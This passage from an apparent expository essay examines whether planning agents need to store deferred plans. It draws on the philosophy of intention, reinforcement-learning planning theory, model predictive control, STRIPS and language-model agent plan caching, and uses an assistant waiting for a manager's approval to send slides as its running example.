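# Stored Plans and Prospective Memory: Do Planning Agents Need to Keep Plans They Will Not Carry Out at Once?

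## What is a stored plan, and how does it differ from one being carried out?

Planning means working out a course of action before taking it. People do it, and so do robots, route-finding programs and software assistants built on large language models. Often the planner starts acting as soon as the plan is ready. A chess program, for example, picks a move and plays it. Other plans are made for later, as when someone decides at breakfast to post a letter on the way home and then spends the day on other things. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied such plans, mostly under different names.

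Suppose that at 9:00 a user tells an assistant program to send slides to a client once the user's manager approves them. The assistant turns to other work. At 11:00 it receives a message in which two colleagues discuss revisions to the slides. The manager's approval arrives at 15:00. A good assistant waits at 11:00 and sends the slides at 15:00 without being asked again. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, without the clock times, to show that remembering the right intention does not guarantee acting at the right time.

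A plan is a represented course of future action, possibly partial or branching, that an agent forms to bring about some outcome. The assistant's plan at 9:00 has one step and a condition. Even this small plan depends on a world model, which is whatever an agent uses to predict how the world will change, with or without its own actions. For instance, the assistant expects that the approval will come as a message and that the slides may change before then. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. Commitment is the state of having settled on an action, so that the agent does not have to decide again when the time comes. The trigger is the time, event or condition at which a plan becomes due, in this case the manager's approval.

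Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, a test that takes language model agents through a simulated week of errands, describe each deferred task by a label, a trigger and an action. Some triggers are times (take asthma medication at 21:00) and some are events (book the appointment when a slot opens in an online portal). If X(t) is the set of tasks still active at step t, then the tasks due at that step are

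D(t) = { τ in X(t) : τ remains valid and its execution condition holds at step t }.

A task in X(t) but not in D(t) has to wait. The definition includes the validity clause because the user may cancel or reschedule a task in the meantime. Under this definition, whether a task is due depends on the task and the world, not on whether the agent notices. If the approval arrives and the assistant overlooks it, the client doesn't get the slides, but the task has still entered D(t).

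### Prospective and retrospective memory

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intended action at the right later moment, while busy with something else. Retrospective memory is remembering past facts and events, typically when someone asks for them. If the user asks at noon what the assistant is supposed to do with the slides, the assistant needs only retrospective memory to answer correctly, but it needs prospective memory to send them at 15:00 without being asked. *TriggerBench* (2026), another test for language models, compares memory tests by whether the model has to start an action without an explicit query.

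Prospective memory needs some retrospective memory, since an assistant that has lost the content of the 9:00 request cannot carry it out. But an assistant can have a perfect record of the request and still do nothing, or do the wrong thing. After the slides are sent at 15:00, the record is still accurate, but an assistant that treated it as a standing obligation would send them again. Bei and colleagues therefore keep a separate set of pending intentions in their software. An item is outstanding only if it is in that set, whether or not it turns up in a search of past conversations.

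### Three features

A stored plan is a plan whose content an agent keeps after the planning is over. It does not control the agent's present behaviour, but the kept content can come to control behaviour later without the agent working the plan out again. A stored plan can also be called a "free-floating plan", though this is only a working label because no field gives the phrase a settled technical meaning.

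The philosopher Michael Bratman describes an ordinary intention for the future in much the same terms. On his account, the intention has to survive until the time of action, and if the agent then sees that the time has come and nothing interferes, "it will control my action then" (Bratman 1987, quoted in Makowski 2016, *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*). The three-feature definition is wider because it does not require the agent to intend anything, so it also covers a plan that someone keeps just in case.

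Control needs a narrow reading. At 10:00 the plan for the slides already makes some difference to what the assistant does: it looks out for messages from the manager, and it does not delete the slide file. If every such influence counted as control, hardly any plan would be a stored one. So a plan controls behaviour, in the sense needed here, when its own steps select what the agent is doing now. (An assistant could of course write "check the inbox every ten minutes" into the plan as a step. Then the checking is execution, and only the sending is in store.)

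Some philosophers would object to the idea of an idle plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes two such views. George Wilson holds that anyone who intends to do something later is already doing something with that intention, if only keeping track of opportunities or biding time. Michael Thompson holds that to intend an act is already to be making progress towards it, however faint. Ordinary speech gives them some support, since people say "she is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before she has taken a single step. But the same entry gives examples that seem hard for both views to explain. A person can plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. A person can also intend to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio, and it is hard to name what action this person is already on the way to performing. Even if Wilson or Thompson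 is right about how to describe intention, the definition requires only that an assistant biding its time has not yet sent any slides.

### Recipes, attitudes and near neighbours

The word "plan" also covers things that nobody intends to do. Martha Pollack, a computer scientist, encountered this while building a program to answer questions about computer mail. To answer well, the program had to infer what the questioner was planning, and that plan might rest on a mistake. *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (Pollack, 1986) therefore separates two views of plans. The data-structure view treats a plan as a collection of actions that achieves a result when someone performs it in the right circumstances. The mental-phenomenon view treats it as a configuration of beliefs and intentions. In Pollack's example, someone plans to find out how Kathy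 is feeling by phoning the hospital, not knowing that Kathy has already gone home. The call will not produce the result, but the caller still has a plan in the mental sense.

Pollack gives six conditions for having a plan, three of them beliefs and three intentions. The agent believes that it can perform each act, that performing all of them will amount to achieving the goal, and that each act plays a role in the plan. It also intends to perform each act, to perform the whole set as a way of achieving the goal, and for each act to play its role. Pollack's notation for intention is convenient for stored plans because it has two time slots. INT(G, a, t2, t1) means that at time t1 agent G intends to do a at time t2. In the slides example, t1 is any moment from 9:00 onwards, t2 is the moment of approval, and the plan is deferred for as long as t1 is earlier than t2. An event trigger fits the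 notation slightly less well, because nobody knows t2 in advance. Pollack also explicitly leaves aside what happens to commitment over time.

Two years later, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used the term "plans-as-recipes" for an agent's knowledge of which actions would achieve which effects under which conditions. Their design for an artificial agent keeps recipes in a plan library, separate from the plans the agent has adopted, and they use the word "plan" on its own only for the adopted ones. Pollack later combined the two views. According to Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, she held that a plan consists of attitudes in someone's mind, directed at an object with a structure of its own. A recipe provides this object but not the intentions.

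Shelved plans fall between these categories. Suppose that at 9:05 the assistant works out how to share the slides through a download link, and keeps the result without deciding to use it. Pollack distinguishes types of action, such as sending slides, from particular actions, which have an agent and a time. Recipes describe types of action, whereas the download-link plan is about these slides, this client and today, so it is more than a recipe. It is a stored plan, but the assistant does not intend any of it and so, by the six conditions, does not "have" the plan. Commercial software already handles plans of this sort. With Docker's *Session Plan Tool*, one agent writes a plan for the current session into a text file and signals when it is ready, and the host program can then pass the next turn to another agent for execution. Before that handover, the file certainly holds a plan in the data-structure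 sense, but it is doubtful that anyone has the plan in the other sense.

A conditional plan is one whose actions depend on what the agent will observe, for example "if the manager approves, send the slides; if the manager refuses, tell the user". Like other plans, it may be deferred, shelved or under way. The more circumstances it covers, the more it resembles a policy. Pollack quotes Bratman's suggestion that a plan, taken as an abstract structure, might be "some sort of partial function from circumstances to actions", and a function that covers every circumstance is a policy. A policy in use still differs from a deferred plan because it selects the assistant's action at 10:00 just as much as at 15:00, so it has no period of waiting.

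A bare goal, at the other extreme, is an outcome without any course of action. The line between a goal and a plan is also not sharp. Bratman and colleagues point out that people often settle on an end and leave the means for later, as when someone decides to pick up a book at the bookstore without choosing a route or a credit card. That decision is a partial plan because it contains at least one action, whereas merely wanting to own the book is a goal.

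| What the agent has | In the slides example | Controls behaviour now? | Commitment? | Stored plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in execution | At 15:00, attaching the slides and sending them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deferred plan | At 10:00, set to send them on approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional plan | "If approved, send; if refused, tell the user" | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | Yes, while idle |
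| Shelved plan | A way to share them by download link, kept just in case | No | No | Yes |
| Recipe | Knowing how to attach a file to a message | No | No | No, it concerns no particular act |
| Bare goal | The client should have the slides | Only by prompting planning | Perhaps, to the outcome | No, it contains no action |
| Habit or policy | Forwarding any file that gets approval | A policy always, a habit on its cue | None needed | No |

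### Three hard cases

At 15:00 the assistant begins on three steps: export the slides as a PDF, send them, and note the time in a log. During the export, the log step is only content, which does not yet control what the assistant does but soon will. An observation by Donald Davidson suggests that the steps not yet carried out might be a stored plan. Almost every action takes time, and on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Davidson's point, a person in the early phases of an action has the same relation to completing it as to future actions not yet begun.

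The definition of a stored plan works better when applied to whole plans than to the steps remaining in a plan already under way. If those steps counted, every plan with more than one step would be a stored plan, and the definition would not distinguish stored plans from plans in execution. A plan is in execution while any of its steps determines the present action. The later steps usually bear on that action too. For example, the assistant exports a PDF because it is about to mail one. Many of the later steps may also not exist yet. The philosopher John Pollock (not the Pollack cited above) argues in *Planning Agents* that people fill in their plans as they go. Someone who walks to the kitchen to make espresso does not plan each footstep beforehand, and may not decide whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first until they reach the machine.

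The rest of a plan already being carried out can become a deferred plan when a later step has its own trigger. This happens if the log entry has to wait for the client's reply and the assistant goes back to its spreadsheet in the meantime. How long the gap must be is a matter of degree. A two-second upload hardly counts and a weekend clearly does, but the amount of other activity in between probably matters more than the length.

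The assistant was halfway down a column of the spreadsheet when the approval came in, so its tidying plan was being carried out at 14:59 and had stopped by 15:01. This interrupted plan is a stored plan if its content persists and the assistant can resume from it, even though nobody set out to store it. Agent software from Stately saves the plan in progress in a snapshot of the run, along with what the agent has applied so far, so that the plan can resume midway. An interrupted plan often lacks an explicit trigger, though, since nobody told the assistant when to go back to the spreadsheet. If the assistant returns, looks at the half-tidied sheet and works out afresh what to do, it is replanning and makes no use of the old plan, however similar the finished sheet may look.

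A trained reflex is not a stored plan either, though it is harder to exclude. An assistant might be trained on thousands of examples until any approval notice makes it forward the file in question. Between notices, this disposition persists, does nothing, and can cause the assistant to forward a file later, so on a loose reading it has all three features. But a plan is a *represented* course of future action, and a reflex need not involve any representation of forwarding the file before the notice arrives.

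A stored plan and a reflex can produce the same message at 15:00, but they differ in other behaviour. A reflex needs no request at 9:00. If the user says at noon that somebody else will send the slides, an assistant with a stored plan can drop that one item, whereas a reflex would still send them. An assistant with a stored plan can also use the plan's content early, so it might notice at 14:00 that it has no address for the client. Philosophers face a similar problem with simple organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* stresses that the question is partly whether a creature can use its mental contents as premises in reasoning, and it cites Kim Sterelny's argument that an explanation by desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one by drives, which need no representation. A reflex elaborate enough to respond to the original request, to its cancellation and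 to a change of addressee would, it seems, contain something that functions as a representation, and "reflex" would no longer be a good name for it.

### Intentions for the future and for the present

The distinction between deferred plans and plans in execution resembles one that many philosophers of action draw between two kinds of mental state. Suppose someone at a meeting resolves to vote for a motion and, when the moment comes, raises a hand. On the usual account, this takes both an intention for the future and an intention for the present. John Searle calls them prior intentions and intentions in action, Bratman calls them future-directed and present-directed intentions, and Alfred Mele calls them distal and proximal intentions. The intention for the future settles the matter in advance and has planning functions, which on Bratman's influential account include closing off deliberation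 and prompting further intentions about means. The intention for the present has the executive functions of starting the movement and sustaining it to the end. One motive for recognising intentions in action is that people often act intentionally without any prior plan, as when someone simply waves an arm.

Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, argues that one kind of intention is enough. She starts with theories, such as Mele's, on which intentions for the future and intentions for the present have the same content. Suppose a person intends to raise an arm in ten minutes. When they realise that ten minutes have passed, they intend to raise it now. For Brozzo, this is a single intention that gained motivational force as time passed. Desires work the same way. Someone who wants to keep a three o'clock appointment sets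 off when the hour approaches, and no one supposes that a special executive desire has to take over.

Other theorists give the intention for the present a more detailed content. Brozzo argues against them that each of the supposed two kinds of intention has both planning and executive functions, using an example from Brian O'Shaughnessy. On Monday a swimmer decides to swim the English Channel at six on Tuesday morning. That intention cannot lapse when the swimmer dives in, because without it the swimmer would lose the motivation to go on. So the intention for the future lasts until the swim is complete and helps to sustain it, which is an executive function. The more specific intention to use the breaststroke has planning functions. It settles which stroke to use for now, though the swimmer may tire early and reopen the question, and it leads to further intentions about how to move the arms.

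How detailed an intention is does not depend on how soon it is to be carried out, either. Mele himself describes a woman who sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and starts running before she has any idea how she will save it. Conversely, one can intend well in advance to drink the particular cup of tea on the desk. Brozzo proposes a hierarchy of intentions of one kind instead of two separate kinds. The intention to do A lies above the intention to do B if and only if one can do A by doing B. Having something to drink lies above drinking champagne, which lies above picking up a glass from the tray. The scheme fits the assistant rather well. "Send the slides" persists from 9:00, and "send them by email, as a PDF" may be added below it at 15:00 or at any time before.

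If Brozzo is right, a deferred plan and a plan in execution can be the same state at different times. The three-feature definition still holds, because it describes only a plan's role at a given time, not what kind of state the plan is. The intention to send the slides, for example, starts selecting the assistant's actions only at 15:00. The argument does not apply to shelved plans, because they are not intentions, and turning one into a deferred plan still requires a new commitment.

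Brozzo's intention gains its force at the right moment *assuming that the subject can keep track of time*, and she leaves open exactly how it then starts the action. The argument needs this assumption, because without it the person with ten minutes to wait would have the intention but never raise their arm. An event trigger requires more than keeping track of time, since the assistant has to see the manager's message and recognise it as the approval. One kind of intention may well be enough to explain both the waiting and the acting, but moving from one to the other still depends on something besides the intention.

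## Why do many planning systems act on a plan as soon as they make it?

Many planning systems never have to wait for the right moment because, like the chess program in the first section, they plan only when it is time to act. Sutton and Barto (2018) call this decision-time planning in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act). The agent starts and finishes planning after it encounters each new state, and the output is a single action. In background planning, the agent instead uses its world model between decisions to improve a policy or value estimates for many situations. Neither kind of planning leaves the agent with a plan that it must hold until the right time to act.

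### One action at a time

A decision-time planner observes the current state and uses its model to simulate possible futures from there, which may extend dozens of moves ahead. It takes only the first action of the most promising future, observes the result, and plans again from the new state.

The Go program AlphaGo used a version of Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position at the root. In each iteration it moves down the tree, favouring moves with high estimated values while still trying others, until it reaches a leaf, where it usually adds one or more new positions. It then plays out the rest of the game with a quick, simple policy and uses the result to update the estimates along the path it took. When time runs out, it plays the move from the root that has the highest estimate or that it has tried most often.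 After the opponent replies, it searches again.

By the time a game-playing program chooses a move, its search tree holds a good deal of planning, including answers to replies that the opponent will not make. Programs typically throw these results away after choosing the move. Sutton and Barto consider this a small loss in many applications, because there are so many states that the program is unlikely to return to the same one soon. Some programs keep the part of the tree below the position they have reached.

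Engineers control robots with much the same loop, called model predictive control. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes a cart that rolls towards a target and must keep a safe distance from a wall, which may also move. At each step the controller estimates the cart's position and velocity and forecasts where the wall will be over the next N steps. It then computes N accelerations that minimise a combination of distance from the target, speed and effort, subject to limits on acceleration and on how close the cart may come to the wall. It applies the first acceleration, then takes new measurements and solves the whole problem again. The remaining N − 1 accelerations were needed to work out the first, but the cart never carries them out. *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives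 the general rule, which is to apply the first input and discard the others.

The system solves again to use the new measurements. If the wall has moved closer, the new plan may have the cart brake earlier or back away. But replanning only finds the best action that is still available. A cart moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the wall is stationary and the cart has 0.15 metres left before the safety limit, no new plan can stop it in time.

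Newer systems use the same loop with learned models. The decision-time planners listed in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) include MuZero, which plays board and video games, and PlaNet, which plans from camera images.

### Why forgetting the plan can cost nothing

The theoretical case for discarding plans is based on the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that move. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The process is fully observed if the agent always sees which state it is in. The Markov property is the condition that p and r do not depend on how the agent reached the current state.

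Let v\*(s) be the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any way of acting can secure from state s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

v\*(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v\*(s′) ], where the sum runs over s′.

The value of a state is what the agent gets by taking the best action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The right-hand side of the equation does not depend on anything before s, so an action that attains the maximum is a best action in s whatever the agent did or planned earlier.

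Lee first shows that the equation has exactly one solution when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at the value function multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. Repeating this from any starting guess therefore leads to the same function.

No agent can beat this function by using memory. Let v_0 be zero everywhere, and let v_n be the result of applying the right-hand side n times to v_0. Suppose an agent's choices may depend on its entire history, including old plans. With no steps left it collects nothing, which equals v_0. Suppose that with n − 1 steps left it can never expect more than v_(n−1). Because p and r do not depend on history, an agent that takes action a in state s with n steps left can expect at most Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v_(n−1)(s′) ]. That is no more than v_n(s), which uses the best action. So the bound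 holds for every n, and v_n approaches the solution of the equation as n grows. An agent that takes a maximising action in each state it meets reaches this bound. Expanding the equation n times along its path gives the reward it expects over n steps plus a remainder of at most γⁿ times a constant, which vanishes as n grows.

The slides from the first section make a three-state example. In state U the slides are unapproved, in state A they are approved but unsent, and in state S the assistant has sent them. Each step lasts an hour, in which the assistant either sends the slides or does other work. Approved slides earn 10 when sent. Unapproved slides earn 4, since the client at least has something. Nothing earns a reward after that. During each hour of other work in U, the approval arrives with probability 0.5, and γ is 0.9. Then:

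- v\*(S) = 0.
- v\*(A) = max(10, 0.9 × v\*(A)) = 10, so the assistant should send.
- v\*(U) = max(4, 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × v\*(U))). If waiting is best, v\*(U) = 4.5 + 0.45 × v\*(U), which gives about 8.18. This is more than 4, so the assistant should wait.

An assistant that forgot its plan every hour and solved these equations again would behave exactly like one that had stored "send on approval" at 9:00. Both would wait while in U and send once in A.

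Two details of the theorem matter in practice: the discount and how far ahead the agent looks. If γ were 1, waiting in A would be worth 10, the same as sending, and an assistant that broke the tie towards waiting every hour would never send the slides. An assistant that considered only the next hour would compare 4 for sending with 0 for waiting, and would send unapproved slides. Looking two hours ahead, it would value waiting at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 6.3 and would wait. Tree search and model predictive control usually look a limited distance ahead, so the theorem applies to them only approximately. Designers compensate by adding an estimate of what happens beyond the horizon, such as the cost that Lee attaches to the last predicted state.

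The theory has also shaped what the field means by planning. An earlier draft of *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. Under this definition, a plan is at most a step towards a policy. The draft also mentions another approach, searching through a space of plans, but sets it aside as hard to apply efficiently to problems with chance outcomes.

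### What background planning keeps

Solving the problem again at every step takes time, and Sutton and Barto recommend background planning where an agent has to respond quickly. Their example is Dyna-Q. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes a in s and acts well from then on. After each real step from s to s′ with reward r, it adjusts the entry:

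Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α sets the size of the adjustment. It also records in a second table, its world model, that a in s led to s′ and r. Then it plans. It picks n earlier state–action pairs at random, looks up in the model what followed, and makes the same adjustment as if each step had just happened again.

In a maze with 47 states, an agent without planning needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route. An agent that took five planning steps per real step needed about five attempts, and one that took 50 needed three. The agent with 50 planning steps had worked out good actions for much of the maze by halfway through its second attempt, while it was still wandering near the start.

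This agent stores a table of numbers. Anyone can read a route from the table by following the highest entry from each state to the next, but the program does not store that route as a unit it could postpone or cancel. The agent chooses every action from the table, so it has a policy but no stored plan.

Stored values can go out of date, too. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps. Dyna-Q never switched to it because its model did not include the new path, and more planning made the agent less likely to explore there. A variant that adds a bonus for actions it has not tried for a long time found the path. A policy can also cover many states that the agent has little reason to visit. In a racetrack problem with 9,115 reachable states, only 599 were on an optimal path from the start.

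Decision-time planning concentrates its effort on the current state but has to repeat that effort, whereas background planning saves its results but spreads its effort over many states. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which gives better behaviour when the agent has to respond quickly. They first compared simple versions that store everything in tables. The decision-time planner simulated taking each action and then following a fixed policy, which improves on that policy by one step. The background planner was a form of Dyna-Q that planned until its values stopped changing. Alver and Precup proved that the background planner does at least as well if the two resulting policies rank in the same order in the model as in the real environment, and that the decision-time planner does at least as well if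 the order is reversed. This is because the background planner exploits the model more fully, which helps if the model is good and hurts if it is bad. Experiments with a series of ten hand-made models, across which the goal moved gradually from the wrong place to the right one, agreed with the proofs.

With modern versions built on neural networks, the advantage shifted to decision-time planning. It did as well as background planning or better, and it was clearly ahead on test tasks that differed from the training tasks, where it could still plan on the spot. The decision-time planner now searched a few steps ahead and then relied on value estimates learned from real experience alone. The background planner could also train its estimates on simulated experience, but errors in the simulations slowed its learning. When it used only simulated experience, it sometimes failed to get close to the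 best possible behaviour.

These results come from small grid worlds, and background planning's early win is partly due to the choice of a decision-time planner that could improve its policy by only one step. Alver and Precup also scored the agents by the reward they collected, which ignores computing time. Most importantly, neither agent kept a plan. The study compared working out an action afresh with looking up stored values, so it does not show whether stored plans would have helped.

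### Whole plans for immediate use

Early robot planners also acted at once, but for a different reason. STRIPS, a program at the Stanford Research Institute, built a complete plan from a description of the starting situation and a goal. Each action has preconditions and two lists, one of the facts it makes true and one of the facts it makes false. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) shows how the program plans to fetch a box from the room next door. The goal is a box in room 1. Pushing box 1 through the door would achieve this, but only if the robot is in room 2 with the box. The robot can get to room 2 immediately by going through the door, so the plan is to do that and then push the box back through it.

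A second program, PLANEX, then carried out the actions, as Fikes (1971) describes in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. In *Hierarchical Robot Planning and Execution System*, Nilsson (1973) called the distinction between generating and executing a plan "usually sharp", and deliberately blurred it by mixing the two at several levels of detail.

*Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) noted that research had so far centred on "simple" plans, in which a single robot carries out a linear sequence of actions to achieve a single goal in a static environment. Such a robot gains nothing by waiting, because it has no other goal to pursue in the meantime and its environment will not become more favourable. It still keeps the plan until it has finished, because making a new one after each step would have been, in the words of Fikes and colleagues,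 "too costly".

For each remaining stretch of the plan, PLANEX had a list of the facts that must hold for that stretch to succeed. It checked these lists starting from the end of the plan. If a box was already in room 1, it stopped. If the robot and the box were both in room 2, it ran the push, even if the robot had never gone through the door under this plan. If the push failed and left both in room 2, it ran the push again. STRIPS made a new plan only when none of the lists matched the situation. PLANEX chose its next action from the current state and needed no record of the steps already taken, so the plan worked rather like a policy for a few situations. PLANEX could not hold back a step that was possible but not yet wanted, because it ran each step as soon as the facts on that step's list were true.

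### Language model agents

Early software agents built on large language models followed both patterns. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023), a post by a company that makes agent software, begins by describing agents modelled on the ReAct paper. In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the language model alternates between writing out some reasoning and taking an action, such as a web search. In LangChain's version, the model chooses a tool and its input, the software runs the tool and records the result, and the model then receives the history so far and chooses the next step.

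Like decision-time planning, this produces one action per round, but such an agent can retain more than a tree search does. If the software keeps the model's written reasoning in the history, a note from round one about what to do in round ten is still available then. This is consistent with the theorem, because the history serves as the agent's state.

LangChain introduced a second type of agent because harder tasks and longer instructions were filling up the models' inputs. A "plan-and-execute" agent first gets a list of steps from a language model, then passes each step to an executor, which in the first implementation was an agent of the older type. The new agents planned only once, at the start. They also needed many more calls to the model, and LangChain admitted that the benefits were still largely theoretical. LangChain's post notes that BabyAGI, another early agent program, already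 replanned on every round.

The fifth step on such a list has to wait for the first four, but the system is already carrying out the plan, and only the end of the fourth step starts the fifth. If the list included "send the slides once the manager approves", the executor would try to carry out that step when it reached it, because LangChain's outline has no branch for postponing a step and doing something else in the meantime.

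### Tails, chunks and macros

Many systems that act at once still keep part of their plans. In model predictive control, the unused part of the last plan makes a good starting guess for the next one. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the usual method of dropping the first action, shifting the rest forward and adding a new last action. The shifted plan also supports the paper's argument that the controller will still have an acceptable solution at the next step.

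Starting from the previous plan can save the solver a lot of work. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) reports a test with 60 control steps, each of which required a plan 40 steps long. The solver needed a median of 13 iterations per step when it started from nothing, but only three when it started from the previous solution, shifted or not. The old plan does not change the solution here. If a problem has a single best solution and the solver runs until it finds it, the starting guess affects only how long that takes. The old plan has more influence if the solver stops early. Lee describes a walking humanoid robot whose controller makes just one round of improvements before each action, so each action depends partly on the previous plan.

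Other systems carry out several actions before they plan again. Some robot policies predict a chunk of future actions from one camera image and one instruction. *ChunkTrust* (2026) analyses 1,600 simulated episodes in which a robot carried out all 50 actions of each chunk before looking again, and proposes a way to choose how many to carry out each time. In a case study from *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026), a controller sets an input every day before a harvest but updates its plan only every five days. The actions for days two to five must be stored until they are due, so these systems need to remember part of a plan. However, they are already carrying out the plan during that time, and only the passage of time triggers each action.

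STRIPS came closest to real storage. After it solved a problem, it could replace the particular boxes, doors and rooms in the plan with variables and save the result as a "macro operator". When a later problem called for something similar, it could use all or part of the macro as a single step. Fikes and colleagues gave the program five problems in a row, with and without this facility:

| Problem | Time without macros (min:s) | Time with macros (min:s) | Actions in the plan, with macros |
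|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:05 | 3:05 | 4 |
| 2 | 9:42 | 3:54 | 6 |
| 3 | 7:03 | 6:34 | 5 |
| 4 | 14:09 | 4:37 | 6 |
| 5 | Not solved | 9:13 | 11 |

There was no gain on the first problem because STRIPS had nothing yet to reuse. The gain on the third was small, but STRIPS could not solve the fifth without its stored macros. This is good evidence that keeping the results of planning can help when planning takes a lot of computation, although we can't tell how often it would help from five problems designed to show off the method.

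However, a macro is only a recipe, because STRIPS must fill in its variables to get a plan for a particular occasion. PLANEX then carries out that plan at once. A recent revival of the method has moved further from stored plans. A 2026 blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports that two of the paper's ideas, replacing particular objects with variables and working backwards from the goal, helped to learn policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

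### What the argument assumes

The case for forgetting plans depends on four assumptions. The first is full observation. The assistant in the example could solve its problem again each hour because it could always see whether it was in U or in A. If the approval appeared on the screen for a minute and then vanished, the two states would look the same an hour later.

Computation must also take no time or resources, or at least take few resources and finish before the agent has to act. The theorem compares only the rewards from different ways of acting and leaves out the computation needed to work them out. STRIPS needed minutes for a plan of six actions, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack based their 1988 design on real agents' limited time to reason.

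The agent's preferences have to stay the same. If it uses different rewards at 15:00 than it did at 9:00, or discounts the future differently, it will be solving a different problem.

Finally, the task must be part of the state or built into the rewards. In the example, the user's request is represented by the 10 points for sending approved slides, which the assistant can consult at any hour. A real assistant receives the request once, at 9:00, and the manager's message at 15:00 may not mention it. A designer can restore the Markov property by adding the request to the state, but the agent then has to keep the request in memory until it is due. Lee's humanoid controller similarly has to store the last torque it applied, because it is penalised for sudden changes.

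## When is keeping a plan better than working it out again?

The Markov argument that forgetting a plan is harmless does not apply to agents that think slowly or see only part of the world. If such an agent's preferences stay the same, whether it should keep a plan depends on how much time and effort planning takes now and later, and on what the agent will still know when it needs the plan.

Take the download link that the assistant worked out at 9:05 in case it could not send the slides by email. Let p be the chance that it will need this plan, and q the chance that the plan will have gone stale by then, for example because the company has switched to another file-sharing service. G is what the assistant gains by having a good plan ready instead of working one out while the client waits, and c is the cost of making and keeping the plan. If the assistant always notices a stale plan and simply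 makes a new one, storing pays when

p(1 − q)G > c.

With p = 0.2, q = 0.25, G = 100 and c = 5, the left-hand side is 15, so the net gain is 10. The gain falls to zero when q reaches 0.75, which takes a little over 13 hours if the plan has a 10% chance of going stale in each hour. A plan would therefore be worth keeping if it was made that morning, but not if it was made the previous afternoon.

The example requires G to be much larger than c, and the usual reason it can be is timing. The assistant does much the same work at 9:05 as it would at 15:00, but at 9:05 it is idle, and by 15:00 a client is waiting. If the work were equally burdensome at both times, G would be no larger than c, and since p(1 − q) is at most 1, storing the plan would bring no net gain. Reuse also makes storing more worthwhile, because the agent makes the plan once and benefits every time it needs it. Sometimes the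 agent has to make the plan anyway, perhaps to find out whether it can accept a request, and then c includes only the effort of keeping it.

### When a stale plan does harm

Suppose the assistant does not notice that the link now opens the slides to the client's whole company, and that this mistake costs H. The net gain becomes

p[(1 − q)G − qH] − c.

With the same numbers and H = 200, this net gain is zero. The assistant could instead check the plan each time it needs to use it, as PLANEX checked its lists of facts. If each check reduces the gain by k and always catches a stale plan, the net gain is p[(1 − q)G − k] − c, which is 8 for k = 10. Checking gives a higher net gain than using the plan unchecked as long as k is below qH, which is 50 here.

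An agent can also make its plans less likely to go stale by making them less specific. Pollock points out that people rarely schedule anything for 3:07:13 PM. He considers this good policy because a plan to do something "this afternoon" is less likely to conflict with whatever comes up later. But a vaguer plan leaves more to work out at the time, so it lowers G as well as q.

In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of letting language model agents reuse plans that do not quite fit. After a successful task, their software removed names and numbers from the record and saved the remaining steps as a general recipe rather than a plan for one occasion. Each recipe was stored under a keyword such as "mean calculation". If a new request produced the same keyword, a small, cheap model adapted the stored steps. Otherwise, a large model planned from scratch.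 This cut costs by about half on average across the workloads tested. Even when no stored recipe ever matched, the extra work added only about 1.3% to the cost, so c was small and a fairly low chance of reuse was enough to make storing recipes worthwhile.

The software normally required an exact match between keywords. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' finances, Zhang and colleagues also tried looser matching:

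| Match required | Requests that used a stored recipe | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Over 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Over 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Looser matching gives the agent more chances to use a stored recipe but makes the recipe more likely to be the wrong one. Exact matching probably reduced accuracy too. With room for only one recipe, the agent answered 92% of the questions correctly, against 85.5% with room for 100. Some of that drop may have come from the small model that adapted the recipes.

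### Storing the facts instead

An agent that cannot see everything has to remember something, but it does not follow that it has to remember plans. A belief state is a probability for each state the world might be in, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

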